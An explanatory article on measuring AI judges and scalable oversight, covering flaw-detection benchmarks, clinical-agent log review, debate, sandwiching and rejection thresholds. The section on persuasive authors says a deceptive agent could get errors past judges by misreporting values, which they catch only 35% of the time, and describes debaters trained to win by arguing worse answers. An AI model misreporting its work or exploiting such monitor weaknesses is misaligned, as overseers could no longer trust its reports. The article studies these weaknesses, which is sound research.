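GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, had the highest score on the flawed problems, at just under 50%. It beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the 340 sound problems, at 30%. Qwen3 models detected fewer than 3% of the flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the sound problems but did not have the same effect on the flawed ones.

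These models are older than the ones that now lead FrontierMath, so their scores are out of date. The difference between the two rankings is more informative. Many of the models confidently answered questions that had no answer, which suggests that they assumed the questions were sound. An auditor has to question what it is given, and being told to look for a fault may change a model's results considerably. SOOHAK's scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of a judge that has been told a solution may be flawed.

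## What the scores say about supervising AI systems

Suppose a judge catches nearly all the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus and usually names the right error. Someone who wants to use it to supervise a capable AI system might reason as follows:

1. The judge finds errors that people have seeded in expert solutions.
2. Seeded errors resemble the errors that matter in real work.
3. A judge that finds errors in one field can find them in others.
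4. The judge still finds errors when the author is trying to persuade it.
5. A judge that works on questions experts have settled also works on questions they can't settle.
6. The judge can therefore help people supervise capable AI.

A score on GPQA Diamond Plus directly measures only how well a judge detects seeded errors in science questions. Evidence about other aspects of supervising AI systems must come from other sources, and it is uneven.

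### Errors in a clinical agent's work

Seeded errors are somewhat artificial, and a judge's average catch rate depends on which kinds of error the test contains. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much this can matter. An AI agent looks up test results and places orders in a simulated hospital's electronic records. Ghafouri took 193 logs of correct work and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six fairly small models with downloadable weights judged the logs.

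A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the faulty logs, including every wrong patient, dose, unit and code. But it caught only 35% of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the records, compared with about 95% of the other seven kinds of error combined. If half of all real errors were misreported values, the same vote would catch only about 65% of errors. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had identified a value that contradicted the records but passed the log because it treated the error as too minor to flag.

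The judges' access to evidence mattered even more. Given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct logs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) was about zero. Seeing the agent's commands helped, and seeing the data returned from the hospital's records raised J by a further 0.39. With the full log, J averaged 0.75. A worked solution to a GPQA question includes most of the evidence needed to check it, but an agent's report may omit the one test result that would show it is wrong, so a GPQA score can't predict how well a judge will do without that evidence.

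Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, had a J of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model of the same size, and it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Combining all six judges raised J only to 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. Adding a simple rule-based checker to the majority vote raised the catch rate from 87% to 97%. The checker couldn't raise a false alarm in this test, because every correct log Ghafouri used had already passed it, but it might in a hospital. Even the strongest judge's warnings would be right only 25% of the time if 1% of logs were faulty, and 63% of the time if 5% were.

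### Law, surgery, medicine and Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* also covers medicine, surgery, US law and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. In medicine, the judge reviews whole solutions. In the other fields, experts marked each sentence of a model's solution as correct or flawed, and the judge has to do the same. The table gives Recchia and colleagues' scores for the best model and the experts, plus the F1 of a judge that marks every item correct, which can be calculated from the number of correct and flawed items.

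| Field | F1, best model | F1, experts | F1, passing everything | Errors named, best model | Errors named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.437 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.671 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.552 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

F1 is again calculated with correct items as the positive class, which makes scores hard to compare across fields. More than two-thirds of the surgery sentences are correct, so a judge that flags nothing scores an F1 of 0.814. The same judge would score 0.552 in Lojban, where most sentences are flawed.

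The experts' narrow leads in surgery and Lojban are doubtful because the experts marked only 20 solutions in each field, and those solutions had a larger share of correct sentences than the ones the models marked. A judge that marked every sentence in the experts' surgery set as correct would have scored 0.869. The experts' lead at naming surgical errors is also doubtful, since it amounts to about one of 39 flawed sentences.

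The models' ranking also changes from field to field. OpenAI's o3 was the best at naming errors in GPQA Diamond Plus, medicine and code. In law, Anthropic's Claude models did well, while o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. In the preprint, however, o3-mini came within four percentage points of the best Claude model on GPQA Diamond Plus. In Lojban, o3 was the only model to match the expert. The law results are the least certain, because that dataset has only 40 solutions.

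Choosing o3-mini to review contracts because of its science scores would probably have been a mistake. Newer models may perform more evenly across fields, but it is safer to test a judge on the kind of work it will review.

### Authors that persuade

A deceptive model might learn to get errors past the judges, but none of these flawed solutions came from a model trained to do that. An agent trying to get an error past Ghafouri's six judges would misreport a value, and the relevant catch rate would then be 35% instead of 87%.

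An explanation can also mislead a judge without being written to deceive. Ghafouri's judges got worse at catching misreported values when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, with J falling by 0.18. The study doesn't establish why, but a false number may look better supported when an explanation repeats it.

Critique and debate are meant to help a judge resist such an author. In a 2022 experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, people who read a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Debate relies on the idea that refuting a false claim is easier than defending one, so an honest debater should have the advantage.

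That idea can fail when the truth is hard to explain. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater that must predict the next word in an unfinished document. The debater may favor the most likely word because of many small statistical cues that it can't turn into an argument, while a less likely word is easy to argue for. If training rewards the debater for convincing the judge, the debater will learn to give the worse answer.

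The prover-verifier game builds the conflict into training. In a 2024 version, one model earned rewards for correct solutions and another for flawed ones, while a smaller verifier learned to tell them apart. The solutions became easier to check but somewhat less accurate. The experiment used grade-school mathematics, so it provides little evidence about graduate-level solutions.

Kenton and colleagues included GPQA questions in their 2024 debates. Across their tasks, judges generally did better with a debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate had mixed results on tasks where the judge could see all the text the debaters had. The models are now old. The GPQA questions also had no annotated errors, so the researchers could count correct verdicts but couldn't tell whether a debater had found the real flaw. In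 a debate on the electron question, for example, the debater defending the right answer, A, might wrongly attack step 1 of the flawed solution. If that attack led the judge to choose A, the debate would still count as a success.

### Sandwiching with annotated errors

A sandwiching experiment needs a weak judge, a stronger model for it to review, and expert labels more reliable than either. The judge reviews solutions first alone, then with help from a critic or a debate. Researchers compare its catch rate and false-alarm rate in the two conditions, and a matcher checks whether the judge, with help, names the error that experts annotated. If the judge's verdicts improve but its explanations don't, the debaters may be persuading it with bad arguments for the correct verdict.

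Recchia and colleagues suggest Llama 3.3 70B as the weak judge because it did worst on several of their datasets. The model under review should be clearly more accurate than this judge but less accurate than the labels. Their examples of suitable tasks include identifying errors in medicine, Lojban and arguments about code, but none come from GPQA Diamond Plus. As models improve, fewer are suitable for review, because the strongest already match or beat the human baselines on most of the datasets. Researchers can still use weaker models in both roles, but they must then assume that the results will hold for stronger ones.

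An experiment of this kind can also succeed without anyone checking the model's work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported in 2022 that people who talked with a model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the others. (Longer conversations may also be a sign of harder questions, so the numbers don't prove that talking to the model did any harm.)

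Copying a model's answers can raise a person's score substantially. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model's answers to the rest, they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%, which is higher than either would score alone. But they catch none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't already answer, which are the ones where oversight is needed.

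### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then gave people more time and outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each choice, read an answer by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

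The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every answer.

After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before it, even when the answers were wrong. If people weigh evidence well, research should on average lower their confidence in a false answer. The research was of some use, since participants moved less toward GPT-4's wrong answers than toward its right ones. But they commonly commented that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and they took this as support. One wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct. GPT-4 also guided the research poorly. For the questions it had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

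GPT-4 misled participants in this experiment without trying to, even though they had recorded their own estimates before they saw its answer. A judge's verdict could mislead its reader in the same way, particularly if the judge is usually right.

The study tested only laypeople, two-choice questions and simple forms of help, and it used GPT-4, which is an old model. Experts might resist a wrong answer better, and a full debate might help where a list of research questions didn't. Recchia and colleagues say their results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any new method with *open consultancy*, in which a model argues for the answer it picks as correct. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which another method had done better.

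### Work without an answer key

All of these tests use questions whose answers experts know, but much of the work that people hope to hand over to AI has no such answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong reported confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

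The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would get 77%. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. The pairs also aren't independent, since they come from only 50 proposals. Every other model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range expected from chance.

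The 77% measures agreement between researchers, so it isn't an accuracy in the sense of the GPQA trials. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher picks it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives a q of about 0.87, so a judge that always picked the better proposal would match the labels only about 87% of the time. If the researchers share mistaken tastes, their mistakes aren't independent, and 87% overstates how often they are right.

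The agreement also depended on discussion and on selecting for confidence. Without either, researchers agreed 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which a discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. No expert can yet say who is right in many of these disagreements.

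The models couldn't discuss their choices with anyone. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. But some of the models' problems had little to do with resources. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

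Models do much better when an experiment can show whether their ideas are right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem, a separate agent runs them, and the score depends on the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 could correct its ideas after each result, whereas a judge of untested proposals has no results to learn from.

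Consensus among several models isn't a reliable substitute for results. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose between possible next steps for recent machine-learning papers. Several models shared some preferences that differed from those of the papers' authors. Nobody knows whose choices were better, but the models may have agreed because they were trained similarly.

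### When one mistake costs more than the other

A judge needs a threshold for rejecting work, even when its skill has been measured well, and the right threshold depends on what happens after the verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* covers open research problems where models produce far more candidate solutions than experts can read. Experts see only what the judge passes, so a discovery may be lost if the judge rejects a valid solution, whereas passing a flawed one only wastes an expert's time. The researchers therefore limit the false-alarm rate, the share of valid solutions the judge rejects, to a level such as 5% and try to catch as many flawed solutions as possible within that limit.

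With a base rate b, a catch rate C and a false-alarm rate F, the number of solutions that experts read for each valid one they receive is:

1 + b(1 − C) ÷ [(1 − b)(1 − F)]

If 95% of candidate solutions are flawed, experts without a judge would read an average of 20 for each valid one. On research-level proofs with a 5% limit on false alarms, 16 votes from the open model gpt-oss-120b caught 36% of the flawed solutions, which would reduce the number they read to about 14. The researchers' own system used the same model and caught 58%, which would reduce it to about 9.

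Their system first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. Afterwards, the model considers each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution, which is easier than reading the entire solution and giving a verdict. The published catch rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. On new solutions, the false-alarm rate could exceed 5%.

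Judging how serious a mistake is matters as much as detecting it. Using stronger models, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. A judge that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have rejected all 11, even though their main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected.

The costs are reversed when a judge supervises an agent that could do harm and nobody reads what it passes. If a judge can estimate the probability that a piece of work is flawed, it should reject the work when that probability exceeds:

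cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A judge's catch rate measured at one threshold is of little use at a very different one. If missing an overdose is 99 times as bad as having a pharmacist check a correct order, the judge should flag every order with more than a 1% chance of being an overdose. But a judge screening proofs should reject only those more than 95% likely to be flawed, if discarding a valid proof is 19 times as bad as making an expert read a flawed one.

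The rule also requires judges to report the probability they are asked for. Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that an agent's action was unsafe, and many of them gave high numbers to actions they had just called safe. They had apparently reported their confidence in the verdict instead, so applying the rule to those numbers would have flagged the actions they were most confident about.
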